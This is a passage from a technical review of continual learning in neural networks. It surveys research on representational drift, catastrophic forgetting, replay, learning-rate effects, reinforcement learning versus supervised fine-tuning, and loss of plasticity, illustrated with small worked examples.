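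The most direct evidence about representations comes from Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about 16,000 famous people, replacing the names with random aliases. They divided the aliases into six groups and trained the model on one group at a time, for five passes each. The average activations for the six groups then lay roughly along a line in training order. A linear probe could tell aliases in the first group from those in the last with about 90 percent accuracy, even for aliases the probe had not been trained on.

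When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed all six groups from the start, the probe's accuracy was 50 percent, no better than chance. When they instead trained the sequential model for another 30 passes on mixed data, the probe's accuracy fell only to about 63 percent. Mixing therefore prevented the trace from forming but did not fully erase it afterwards. They suggest that gradient descent puts little pressure on a network to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the objective. Two networks can therefore have different representations even after long training on the same mixture, because their earlier training data came in a different order.

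### An experiment that would isolate the effect

None of these experiments isolates the effect of i.i.d. sampling on representational drift. To isolate it, a researcher could take a checkpoint whose performance on a narrow task, such as subject–verb agreement, has levelled off, and continue training it in four ways, with several random seeds for each. All four would use the same constant learning rate and start from the same optimiser state.

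| Continued training | What a comparison with independent draws would test |
|---|---|
| Independent draws from the original mixture | – |
| Long blocks from one source at a time, with the same overall mixture | Independence |
| Independent draws from a gradually changing mixture | Identical distribution |
| Independent draws from the original mixture in much larger batches | Sampling noise |

The researcher would measure the representations of the same held-out inputs after equal numbers of steps, and count a change as drift only where performance had stayed flat. For the blocked data, the researcher would measure after complete cycles through the sources, because otherwise the results would mostly reflect the latest block. If i.i.d. sampling prevented drift, the representations under independent draws would change by no more than the measurement noise. If sampling noise drove the drift,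 they would keep changing, but more slowly with larger batches.

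## What happens when training continues on different data?

When training moves to different data, nothing in the new objective preserves what the network learned before, so performance on the old task often falls. Sometimes the network has lost the information it needs for that task, but often the information is still in its activations and the readout no longer extracts it.

### How new data disturb old features

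*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting in terms of features, each of which a layer encodes as a vector in activation space. Training on new data can rotate this vector or change its length. If it rotates towards another feature's vector, a readout for either feature picks up some of both. If it shrinks, overlapping features mask it. Even if the feature stays distinct, the old readout may still read from its old direction.

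In their simplified model, the output is ŷ = w·Φf. Here f lists how strongly each feature is present in the input, the columns φ_i of Φ are the features' directions, and w is the readout for the new task. An average step of gradient descent on the squared error changes a feature's direction by

Δφ_i = −η E[(ŷ − y) f_i] w,

where y is the correct answer, η is the learning rate and E is the average over the new data. So the feature moves along the new readout, by an amount that depends on the errors the network makes when the feature is present.

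Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0), and the old readout, also (1, 0), gives its strength exactly. The new task requires the same answer but uses the readout (−0.6, 0.8), which we hold fixed for simplicity. The new readout initially gives −0.6 instead of 1, so training moves the feature along (−0.6, 0.8) until it reaches (0.04, 1.28). The new readout then gives 1, and the old one gives 0.04. Measured with the old readout, the network seems to have forgotten almost everything, but a readout of (0, 0.78) would recover the feature almost perfectly.

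Suppose the old task also used a second feature, with direction (0, 1), that never appears in the new data. The second feature gets no gradient and stays where it is, but the first now points in almost the same direction. Masip and colleagues measure how exclusively a layer encodes a feature with (φ_i·φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)². This falls from 1 to 0.62 for the first feature and to 0.38 for the second, even though the second never moved. A readout can still separate the two, but only by multiplying the first unit's activation by 25, which amplifies any noise in it by the same factor.

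In this model, the gradient doesn't change features that the new data never activate, though weight decay can still shrink them. The largest changes occur when both tasks use a feature but require it to have opposite effects on the output.

*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) describes forgetting in terms of weight changes. At a minimum of the old task's loss, the gradient is zero, so a small weight change Δθ raises the loss by about ½ΔθᵀHΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If training on new data moves the weights in a direction where the old loss is flat, the old representation can change without any forgetting. Moving the weights the same distance in a direction where the loss curves steeply can ruin performance on the old task.

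### Is the information lost or only hidden?

One test is to refit a probe on the changed network. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) did this for image classifiers that had learned two tasks in sequence. A linear realignment of the new activations restored most of the accuracy on the first task. Recovery was incomplete for every training method except Learning without Forgetting, so misalignment doesn't explain all of the damage.

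One way to test whether a model has lost old knowledge is to retrain it briefly on the old task. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on an old task collapsed within about 150 steps of training on a new one. The experimenters then trained each checkpoint for one epoch on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts in the test half should score near zero, and one that had kept them should score near 100 percent. They concluded that the collapse did not reflect a real loss of knowledge. This test works best when the facts are unrelated, like the details of invented people, because training on one half then can't teach the model the other.

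In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then on biographies of new people whose details overlapped only with B's. Recall of A collapsed, partly returned as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly eroded. The model never saw A again, so the recovery had to come from knowledge that survived the collapse. When the new details overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly instead.

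They explained the collapse with a small associative memory, which maps a key (the subject of a fact) to an answer. All keys share a common component, whose share of each key is α. At first, nearly all the errors on the new facts call for the same correction, which is to favour the region of the vocabulary that contains the new answers. Each old hidden state h_a therefore moves as

dh_a/dt = −αδ̄,

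where δ̄ is the average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their hidden states. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact. For example, if a correct old answer scores 5 and its best rival among the new answers scores 3, a shift that adds 4 to all the new answers makes the rival win, 7 to 5. The old answers keep their order among themselves, and subtracting the shift brings the right one back.

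The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length before the readout. When a large shift is common to all the hidden states, the part specific to each fact takes up less of that length. This helps early on, because the specific parts for the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift weakens the signal for them, so training shrinks it, which also makes the old facts recoverable again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the final erosion.

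When Palit and colleagues removed the part of the weight update that acts on the shared component, the memory recalled A almost completely. Removing one direction from each weight update also restored old facts in a pretrained language model. During ordinary training, however, that model recovered old facts only when the answers could not be predicted from the new subjects.

Adding the same vector to every hidden state doesn't change the distances between them. CKA subtracts the mean before comparing hidden states, so CKA measured before normalisation would stay at 1 while recall collapsed.

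### How training methods shape drift

The networks in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* learned much longer series of tasks. ResNet-18, an image classifier, learned 20 tasks of five ImageNet classes each. A recurrent network, which carries its activity from one moment to the next, learned 18 cognitive tasks, such as responding towards or away from a stimulus.

The study compared naive training with three kinds of protection. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds the penalty (λ/2) Σ_k F_k (θ_k − θ*_k)² to the loss, where θ*_k is a weight's value after an old task and F_k estimates its importance to that task. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses distillation. It keeps a copy of the network from before the new task and penalises differences between the two networks' outputs on the new images. Replay used 300 stored examples per old class.

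| Method in ResNet-18 | What it holds in place | Performance | Representation of the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | Nothing | Learned each new task, quickly lost earlier ones | Changed, with forgetting |
| EWC | Important weights | Learned later tasks poorly | Almost frozen |
| LwF | Outputs | Kept earlier tasks better than naive training, and went on learning | Drifted at an intermediate rate |
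| Replay | Answers on stored examples | Best overall retention, and learned the whole series | Drifted steadily |

With replay, later layers drifted faster than early ones. The similarities between images changed much less than the activations for each image, and images of the same class stayed clustered. In the recurrent network, replay kept accuracy at or above 95 percent on almost every old task. After 17 further tasks, the correlation between a unit's old and new time courses had fallen to about 0.43, while the correlation for average activity was still about 0.63. Without replay, the hidden states at distant checkpoints were almost uncorrelated.

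The experimenters did not match the methods on how well they retained old tasks or learned new ones, and they set the EWC penalty very high. The table therefore shows what each method did at one setting and doesn't rank them.

A further experiment varied drift within a single method, replay, by penalizing changes in the activations for first-task images in the last two stages of ResNet-18. Stronger penalties reduced drift while accuracy on the first task held steady, but the network learned new tasks less well.

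Anchoring probably impairs learning because it prevents more weight changes than necessary. Old and new images pass through the same weights, and many weight changes that help with new images would alter the activations for old images without altering the network's answers for them. In the earlier two-unit example, the activations could rotate from (3, 1) to (−1, 3) as long as the readout rotated too. Unlike replay, anchoring prevents this rotation.

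Drift may be a by-product of the weight changes that learning requires, so this result doesn't show that drift itself helps a network learn. A different anchor might suppress drift with less harm to learning.

### Raising the learning rate again

Developers often continue pretraining a finished language model on new text, such as code or medical articles. The learning rate is usually low by the end of the original run, so they may raise it again, which is called re-warming. This lets the model learn faster, but it also makes the new data change the old weights more.

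*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) compared constant learning rates of 0.0000375 and 0.000112, about three times higher, and found much less forgetting at the lower rate. A high rate can still be better for the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the training loss jumped in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and jumped further at higher rates. It then fell below its starting point, and ended lower at the higher rates.

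Old abilities can also dip and then recover, which researchers call the stability gap. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes it as still poorly explained. The common shift that Palit and colleagues found might account for some of these dips, but their study covered the recall of facts, not broad abilities.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off in small models that had learned English and then trained on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting, with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. Models pretrained at a high learning rate forgot less, perhaps because high rates lead to flatter minima.

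### Why a little replay goes a long way

The usual remedy for forgetting is to replay some of the old data. According to *Beyond Static Models*, a share of 5 to 15 percent consistently preserves general abilities, though the best share depends on the model and the task.

A model with two weights shows how such a small share of replay can be enough. Suppose the new loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and the old loss is ½w₁², and training starts at (0, 0), where the old loss is zero. Gradient descent on new data alone ends at (1, 1), where the new loss is zero but the old loss has risen to 0.5. Both losses are zero at (0, 2). With any replay, this is the only minimum of the combined loss, so training must eventually reach it. The share of replay affects only the speed. With a learning rate of 0.1, the old error fades over roughly 2,000 steps at 1 percent replay and 400 steps at 5 percent. *Towards Understanding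 Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that with replay, training converges to a different point, one that retains old knowledge.

This works only if some setting of the weights suits both tasks, which requires spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English, using either 20 or 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then trained them on Spanish. To limit forgetting, they had each pretrained model generate text and penalised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on it,

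KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q),

which measures how far the new model's probabilities, q, have moved from the old model's, p. The lightly trained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one was close to its storage capacity and could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

A KL penalty against forgetting doesn't need the old data, because the text a language model generates resembles what it trained on. When a model with 205 million parameters was moved from general web text to mathematics, a KL penalty on the model's own text prevented forgetting about as well as a penalty on the original data. A LoRA adapter learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and also forgot more.

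For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose training data aren't public, Marek and colleagues also tried another model's pretraining data. Penalising changes in Llama's predictions on this text almost eliminated forgetting. But training Llama to predict the same text caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because the model then had to learn another new distribution.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, studied which knowledge is most at risk. They taught GPT-2 Large (0.7 billion parameters) facts about concepts with invented names, then trained it on biographies. For each concept, they identified the smallest circuit they could find that preserved 70 percent of the model's performance. The circuits became denser as the model learned the concepts. When training switched to biographies, density rose briefly and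 then declined.

The concepts that the model had learned most strongly also tended to be forgotten most. The rank correlation between a circuit's density and later forgetting was 0.46. Similar concepts interfered with one another, as the overlapping-features model would predict. When the model learned a concept alongside its 100 closest relatives, it gave the right answers an average probability of 57.5 percent, compared with 75.9 percent alongside the 100 least related concepts. Circuits of closely related concepts also shared more connections.

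Yao and colleagues then used circuit density to decide what to replay. They trained GPT-2 Large on recent real-world facts, continued training it on biographies, and tested how many of the earlier facts it retained.

| Replay ratio | Accuracy with random replay | Accuracy when replaying concepts with the densest circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | – |
| 0.01 | 11.8% | 22.5% |
| 0.05 | 40.4% | 51.6% |
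| 0.10 | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| 0.50 | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Even a 1 percent replay ratio helped, but 5 percent was far from enough to preserve these facts. Specific, recently learned facts may need more replay than the broad abilities the survey discussed.

The best amount of replay can also change during training. *Replay on Demand* (2026) chooses each batch from old and new examples together, according to how much the model could still gain from them. Replay increases as forgetting appears and concentrates on the sources most at risk of being forgotten. This method matched or beat fixed replay ratios.

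Replay can also improve performance on the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a result by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general text made learning from the target data up to 2.06 times as efficient.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, often from another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with each method on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the model's other abilities much better.

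The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the new model, measured on the new task. It explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71 percent in the language model. In the classifier, changes in activations explained only 52 to 55 percent, and changes in weights no more than 58 percent. The amount a network's representations change is therefore only a rough guide to how much it forgets.

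Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one way 60 percent of the time and correctly in another way 10 percent of the time, and is otherwise wrong. Reinforcement learning that only rewards correctness would ideally keep the two correct answers in proportion, at about 86 and 14 percent. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is then ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. If a teacher always gives the second answer, imitation ends with that answer 100 percent of the time, at a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. Both models are always right, but the second has moved much further from where it started. (This is the divergence in Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem. The best predictor is the same measure with the two models swapped.)

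Supervised fine-tuning can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if it uses the right examples. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change an image classifier least. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the explicit KL penalty usually made little difference, so they attribute the advantage to training on the model's current answers. With supervised fine-tuning, the model forgot much less when it generated fresh training examples at the start of each epoch.

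But training on the original model's correct answers alone was not enough. This is puzzling because those answers would also split 86 to 14 in the example above, so imitating them should change the model as little as reinforcement learning does. One possible reason is that repeated training on a limited sample makes the model fit those particular answers too closely.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents a model as a mixture of an old and a new behaviour. In this theoretical setup, supervised training on new examples alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero, even though the model could represent both.

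The difference is also visible inside the networks. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the trained models' representations of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's, using a version of CKA based only on nearest neighbours. Similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning disrupted more of a Qwen model's original circuits than reinforcement learning did, though the model also learned the new task faster.

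Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always do worse than reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from the answers of a larger Qwen3 model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside its training data, it beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. A Gemma model with the same teacher forgot much more broadly, which suggests that fine-tuning does less damage when the teacher is similar to the student.

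Reinforcement learning on a series of tasks can still benefit from replay. With Qwen3-4B, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a final average score of 49.9 percent without replay and 64.5 percent with a 5 percent replay ratio, close to the 65.3 percent from training on all the tasks together. But backward transfer, the effect of later training on earlier tasks, was slightly positive without replay and slightly negative with it, so the gain must have come mostly from learning each task better, not from forgetting less.

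### Geometry after pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also had opposite effects on effective rank in Tülu-3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues followed through three stages of training after pretraining. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and again during preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

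The fall in rank came with less varied answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning made the model more likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts, but less likely to solve one within 256. Li and colleagues present the link between rank and variety as a correlation. The stages came in a fixed order, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning would have done to a model that had skipped the first two.

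A lower effective rank is compatible with the similarity of 0.94 that Shenfeld and colleagues found in a different model, because variance can become more concentrated in the leading directions while most inputs keep the same neighbours.

Geometry changes far more when the new data aren't text. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series, which are sequences of measurements. Averaged over its 28 layers, the model's effective rank on text fell from about 165 to 25, and it became much worse at predicting text. On time series, the average rank fell only from about 50 to 27. Rank on time series fell in the early and late layers but rose in the middle layers.

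An identical network that started from random weights changed differently, with its effective rank on time series falling from about 440 to 10 within 500 steps. Yet after training, a middle layer had very similar geometry in both networks for simple test signals such as sine waves, with a CKA of 0.86 to 0.99. The pretrained network learned faster, and Roger and colleagues argue that it reused directions it had already formed for patterns in text, such as repetition.

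They interpret the fall in rank on text as catastrophic forgetting of language-specific directions. The model had clearly lost the ability to predict text, but effective rank can't show how much of its knowledge survived. Briefly retraining the model on some of the old text and testing it on the rest would measure this more directly.

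## Do networks lose the ability to learn as training goes on?

Some networks lose the ability to learn, most clearly small ones that train on hundreds or thousands of different tasks in a row. Language models pretrained on shuffled text usually still learn from fine-tuning, but after very long pretraining, fine-tuning can do more damage to their existing abilities.

### Two ways to fail

A network with reduced plasticity may be unable to fit new training data, or it may fit them but do worse on unseen examples than a fresh network with the same training. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, call these failures loss of trainability and loss of generalisability. Random labels test only trainability, because they contain no pattern that could carry over to unseen examples. Both failures differ from forgetting, since a network can remember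 every old task and still be unable to learn the next one.

The best-known experiments come from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired up 1,000 classes of photographs from ImageNet to make a long series of two-way tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network with 250 passes through 1,200 images, then tested it on 200 others. The tasks don't get harder, so falling accuracy means the network is getting worse at learning. Accuracy reached 88 percent on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, networks with standard training did little better than a linear model, and at some learning rates did worse.

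In another experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to classify five classes of image from the CIFAR-100 collection, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting couldn't explain a decline. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

Dohare and colleagues also made a series of 800 tasks from the MNIST digits by shuffling the pixels differently for each one. Accuracy rose over the first few tasks and then fell steadily. In shorter runs, the decline was worst in networks with 100 units per layer, but it occurred even in networks with 10,000.

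### Why a dead unit stops learning

Suppose a network has one hidden unit and computes ŷ = v·max(0, wx + b), where every input x is positive. This kind of unit is called a ReLU. The parameters start at w = 1, b = 0 and v = 1, so the output initially equals the input.

The network now trains on an example with x = 2 and a correct answer of −3. The output is 2, so the error is 5. For the loss ½(ŷ − y)², the gradient is 10 for w, 5 for b and 10 for v. One step with a learning rate of 0.2 changes the parameters to w = −1, b = −1 and v = −1.

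The unit's sum is now −x − 1, which is negative for every positive input, so its activation is always zero. Suppose the next task is to output x. For x = 2, the network outputs 0 and the loss is 2. But the gradients for w and b are zero, as they were for the earlier unit that was inactive on every input. The gradient for v is also zero, because it is proportional to the activation. More training therefore changes nothing, even though the original parameters would solve this task perfectly.

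So the network's expressive capacity is intact. The older phrase "capacity loss", which Lyle, Rowland and Dabney used in the title of a 2022 paper on reinforcement learning, can therefore mislead readers into thinking that the network has become too small for the task.

*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) separates the two problems by splitting a network's excess loss into two parts. The plasticity gap is the current loss minus the lowest loss the architecture could reach. The approximation gap is that lowest loss minus the loss of the true function. In the example, the plasticity gap is 2 and the approximation gap is 0. If the task were to output x², even the best parameters would leave some error, because a single unit can't produce a curve. Adding units would reduce that error, but gradient descent still couldn't revive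 the dead unit.

A unit can be dead on one set of inputs and not on another. An input below −1 would give this unit a positive sum, and it could learn again. In a deeper network, changes in earlier layers can also let a dead unit learn again. Even so, dead units accumulated in the shuffled-digit experiment. At one learning rate, up to 25 percent of units were dead after 800 tasks. With the Adam optimiser, the share levelled off at around 60 percent.

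### Other things that slow learning

Weights often grow during training, which can make each step less effective. In many networks, normalisation makes a layer's output depend on the direction of its weights but not on their length. A step of 0.1 at right angles to a weight vector of length 1 turns it by 5.7 degrees. If the vector has grown to length 10, the same step turns it by 0.57 degrees. With plain gradient descent, the gradient also shrinks tenfold, so the turn is about 0.06 degrees.

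*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) uses an effective learning rate, which depends on both the scheduled learning rate η and the norm of the weights ‖θ‖. It is η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent and η/‖θ‖ for optimisers such as Adam, whose steps don't shrink with the gradient. As the weights grow, the effective rate can fall a long way even if η stays the same.

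Sharper curvature slows learning in a different way, by limiting the learning rate. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature c, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, so training diverges if η is greater than 2/c. If two directions both have a curvature of 1, a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. If the curvature of one direction rises to 100, the learning rate has to stay below 0.02. At 0.01, the distance along the other direction takes 69 steps to halve.

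The effective rank of the activations also tends to fall as plasticity declines. Dohare and colleagues point out that a low-rank solution may be fine for the current task but a poor starting point for the next, because many units add little information beyond what the others provide.

Rosseau and colleagues argue that in each of these problems, a gradient step changes the outputs easily in some directions and barely at all in others. To a first approximation, one step changes the outputs by −ηJJᵀg, where J is the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each parameter, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. Every entry of J is zero for the dead unit.

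No single symptom reliably predicts plasticity loss. In the shuffled-digit experiment, dropout made plasticity loss worse, even though the share of dead units, weight size and effective rank were all similar to those under ordinary training.

### How gradient descent gets trapped

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, ask why further training doesn't repair these problems. Their answer is that some sets of parameter settings are invariant, meaning that the gradient at every point in the set points along it. A network that enters such a set stays there. (For curved sets, this holds only in the limit of very small steps.)

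A dead unit gives one such set, because its incoming weights can't change. Duplicated units with identical weights give another because, as in the widening example, gradient descent never separates them. Joudaki and colleagues prove that the weights don't have to be identical. Suppose two units both have activation h, and they feed two units in the next layer. The weights into one are 1 and 3, and the weights into the other are 3 and 1, so both sums are 4h. If the totals going out of the two later units also match, all four weights have the same gradient, so the totals stay equal and the units remain duplicates.

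Sampling noise doesn't free the network, because the gradient for every example also points along the set. Independent noise in each weight can free it, so the traps are often unstable in practice even though they are exact in theory. When Joudaki and colleagues duplicated the units of trained networks and continued training, the duplicates stayed together under both stochastic gradient descent and Adam. In simple networks, one step with noise equal to 1 percent of the gradient's size was enough to start separating them. Vision transformers also escaped after a small disturbance but didn't move far away.

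Ordinary training can push a network towards these traps. Late in training, a classifier's activations for images of the same class often become nearly identical, which lowers their rank and favours duplicate units. In Ratzon and colleagues' corridor experiments, noise pushed networks towards flatter solutions with more silent units. If those units stay silent on later tasks, drift that doesn't affect current performance may make future learning harder.

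Joudaki and colleagues trained four kinds of network on 40 tasks in sequence, each with five image classes. Dead or duplicate units became more common as training accuracy fell. This agrees with the theory, although it doesn't show that these units caused the whole decline.

### Do the data have to change?

Networks can lose plasticity even when the environment stays the same. Dohare and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk, with constant floor friction. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. But the training data weren't i.i.d., because the robot's behaviour, which kept changing, determined what it experienced.

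Warm-starting, which means training on part of a dataset before training on all of it, is a closer comparison with i.i.d. training. Lyle and colleagues trained networks for 70 passes through a random 10 or 50 percent of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then for 70 passes through the full set. With ordinary training, these networks did worse on unseen images than networks trained on the full set from the start. The partial and full sets contained the same kinds of images, so repeating a small sample many times probably caused the problem.

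In the same study, Lyle and colleagues connect this result to grokking, or delayed generalisation. A small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 117 from 20 percent of the possible pairs. At a low learning rate, it fitted those pairs without learning to add the others. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 made it generalise, even after several hundred thousand steps, while raising it to 0.001 did not. They suggest that both kinds of network are stuck with poor features because their updates are too small relative to their weights. On this view, the networks can still learn better features, and whether they do depends on the effective learning rate.

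A high effective learning rate isn't always enough for a network to generalise. In one experiment, a transformer with added layer normalisation failed to generalise until the scale of its attention inputs was also allowed to shrink.

Networks can keep more of their ability to learn when the data change gradually. Liu and Mou trained a four-layer network on MNIST digits with random labels, which they replaced for each new task. After 50 abrupt changes, its accuracy on the training data had fallen from 100 percent to chance. They made the changes gradual by blending the old labels into a uniform distribution over all ten digits, then blending that into the new labels. In a comparison of step sizes, accuracy stayed nearly perfect when they divided each change into 50 steps, while larger steps preserved less plasticity. In the main experiment, accuracy still declined slightly after about 35 tasks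 with gradual changes.

One explanation is based on how the shape of the loss function changes. If it changes gradually, its minimum moves only a little at a time, and gradient descent can follow it. An abrupt change can leave the parameters in a region from which gradient descent reaches only a poor solution.

Blending through uniform labels might also help because a network can fit them with small outputs, which may keep its weights small. But a method without this stage also worked. Liu and Mou trained a cut-down version of T5-small, a language model, on a series of letter ciphers, gradually replacing examples of one cipher with examples of the next. The model's score on unseen text stayed high, whereas it fell to 20 percent after 50 ciphers when the changes were abrupt. Networks may therefore lose less plasticity in a slowly changing setting than benchmarks with sudden, unrelated tasks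 suggest.

### Longer pretraining and fragile language models

Language models are normally pretrained on one broad mixture of data rather than thousands of unrelated tasks. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested the effect of longer pretraining by fine-tuning checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3 percent lower on instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token model, and about 2 percent lower on several tests of reasoning and knowledge. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. It did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

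To study the cause, the researchers pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained on more tokens. At first, the improvement from extra pretraining outweighed the extra damage, but eventually the damage grew faster than the improvement.

The two-mode linear network from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose the network has d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs, and the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of γ. Learning a mode of strength s removes s² from the squared error but adds 2dγ²s to the expected damage from noise. With d = 2 and γ = 0.6, learning the strong mode (s = 4) removes 16 and adds 5.76. Learning the weak mode (s = 1) removes 1 and adds 1.44, so the later stage of training improves the network without noise but makes the noisy version worse.

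This is greater fragility, not an inability to learn. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned 30-million-parameter models on six tasks, choosing the best learning rate for the new task each time. They then checked whether very long pretraining eventually worsened results on unseen examples of the new task or on ordinary web text.

| New task | New task got worse | Web text got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | No | Yes |
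| Python code | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of film reviews | No | Yes |
| Entailment | Yes | Yes |
| Classifying questions | Yes | No |
| Questions about social situations | No | No |

Three of the six tasks show only fragility. Entailment and question classification also show a loss of plasticity relative to earlier checkpoints. The drop in OLMo-1B's instruction following could reflect either fragility or a loss of plasticity, because following instructions well also depends on abilities that fine-tuning may have damaged.

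Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the fragility to the falling learning rate in pretraining. In full-batch gradient descent, sharpness (the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction) tends to rise until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, so cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this limit from about 20 to about 200. They estimated sharpness in language models by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. Forgetting during later fine-tuning of SmolLM3 also jumped when the rate began to fall, as did the change in its representations.

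In four models with about a billion parameters, higher learning rates during fine-tuning also caused more forgetting and more representational change, even when the models reached the same training loss. Suppose, for example, that the loss along one step is ½(1 − α)², where α is the step's length, and the representations rotate in proportion to α. A step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.18, and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. The longer step rotates the representations five times as far but lowers the loss less than three times as much. A sharper starting point has the same effect as a longer step.

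Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as shifted towards plasticity, because these models learn new features and lose old ones more readily. This is nearly the opposite of how a network full of dead units behaves.

The falling learning rate may not be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still found more fragility after longer pretraining. But longer runs spend more steps at low rates, which might give sharpness more time to rise. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for a causal link is partly correlational. The data mixture often changes at the same stage, which could also contribute.

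Pretraining loss is an incomplete guide to how well a model will adapt. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares nine versions of OLMo-2-1B, pretrained with three strengths of weight decay and three learning rates. At each learning rate, stronger weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems. The model with the best pretraining performance was not always the best after fine-tuning. "Plasticity" here means the final score after fine-tuning, so a higher score could reflect better learning, less damage or both.

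### Remedies and what they cost

Dohare and colleagues restored plasticity by regularly replacing the least useful units, a method they call continual backpropagation. They score each unit by its average activation multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Each replacement starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't affect the output at first. In a layer with 512 units, they replaced about one unit every 200 updates. The method eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and left almost no dead units. But a unit that is useless now may have been useful for an old task, and replacing it discards what it learned.

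Penalising large weights, known as L2 regularisation, takes less compute but works less consistently. On the paired ImageNet tasks, it let networks keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. For the walking robot, it kept the weights too small for the robot to settle into good behaviour. In Liu and Mou's random-label experiment on MNIST, a network with the penalty declined as quickly as one without it. A related method, Shrink and Perturb, also adds random noise to the weights. It nearly eliminated plasticity loss on the shuffled digits, but too much noise made plasticity loss much worse.

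Re-warming the effective learning rate can help a network replace its old features. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 10 percent of CIFAR-10, then switched to the full dataset. When they raised the rate at the switch and rescaled the weights so that they couldn't grow, the networks ended up as accurate as those that had all the data from the start. Raising the rate without controlling the size of the weights worked less well. In reinforcement learning on Atari games, repeated re-warming sometimes made training unstable. Stopping after ten cycles and keeping the rate constant gave much better results.

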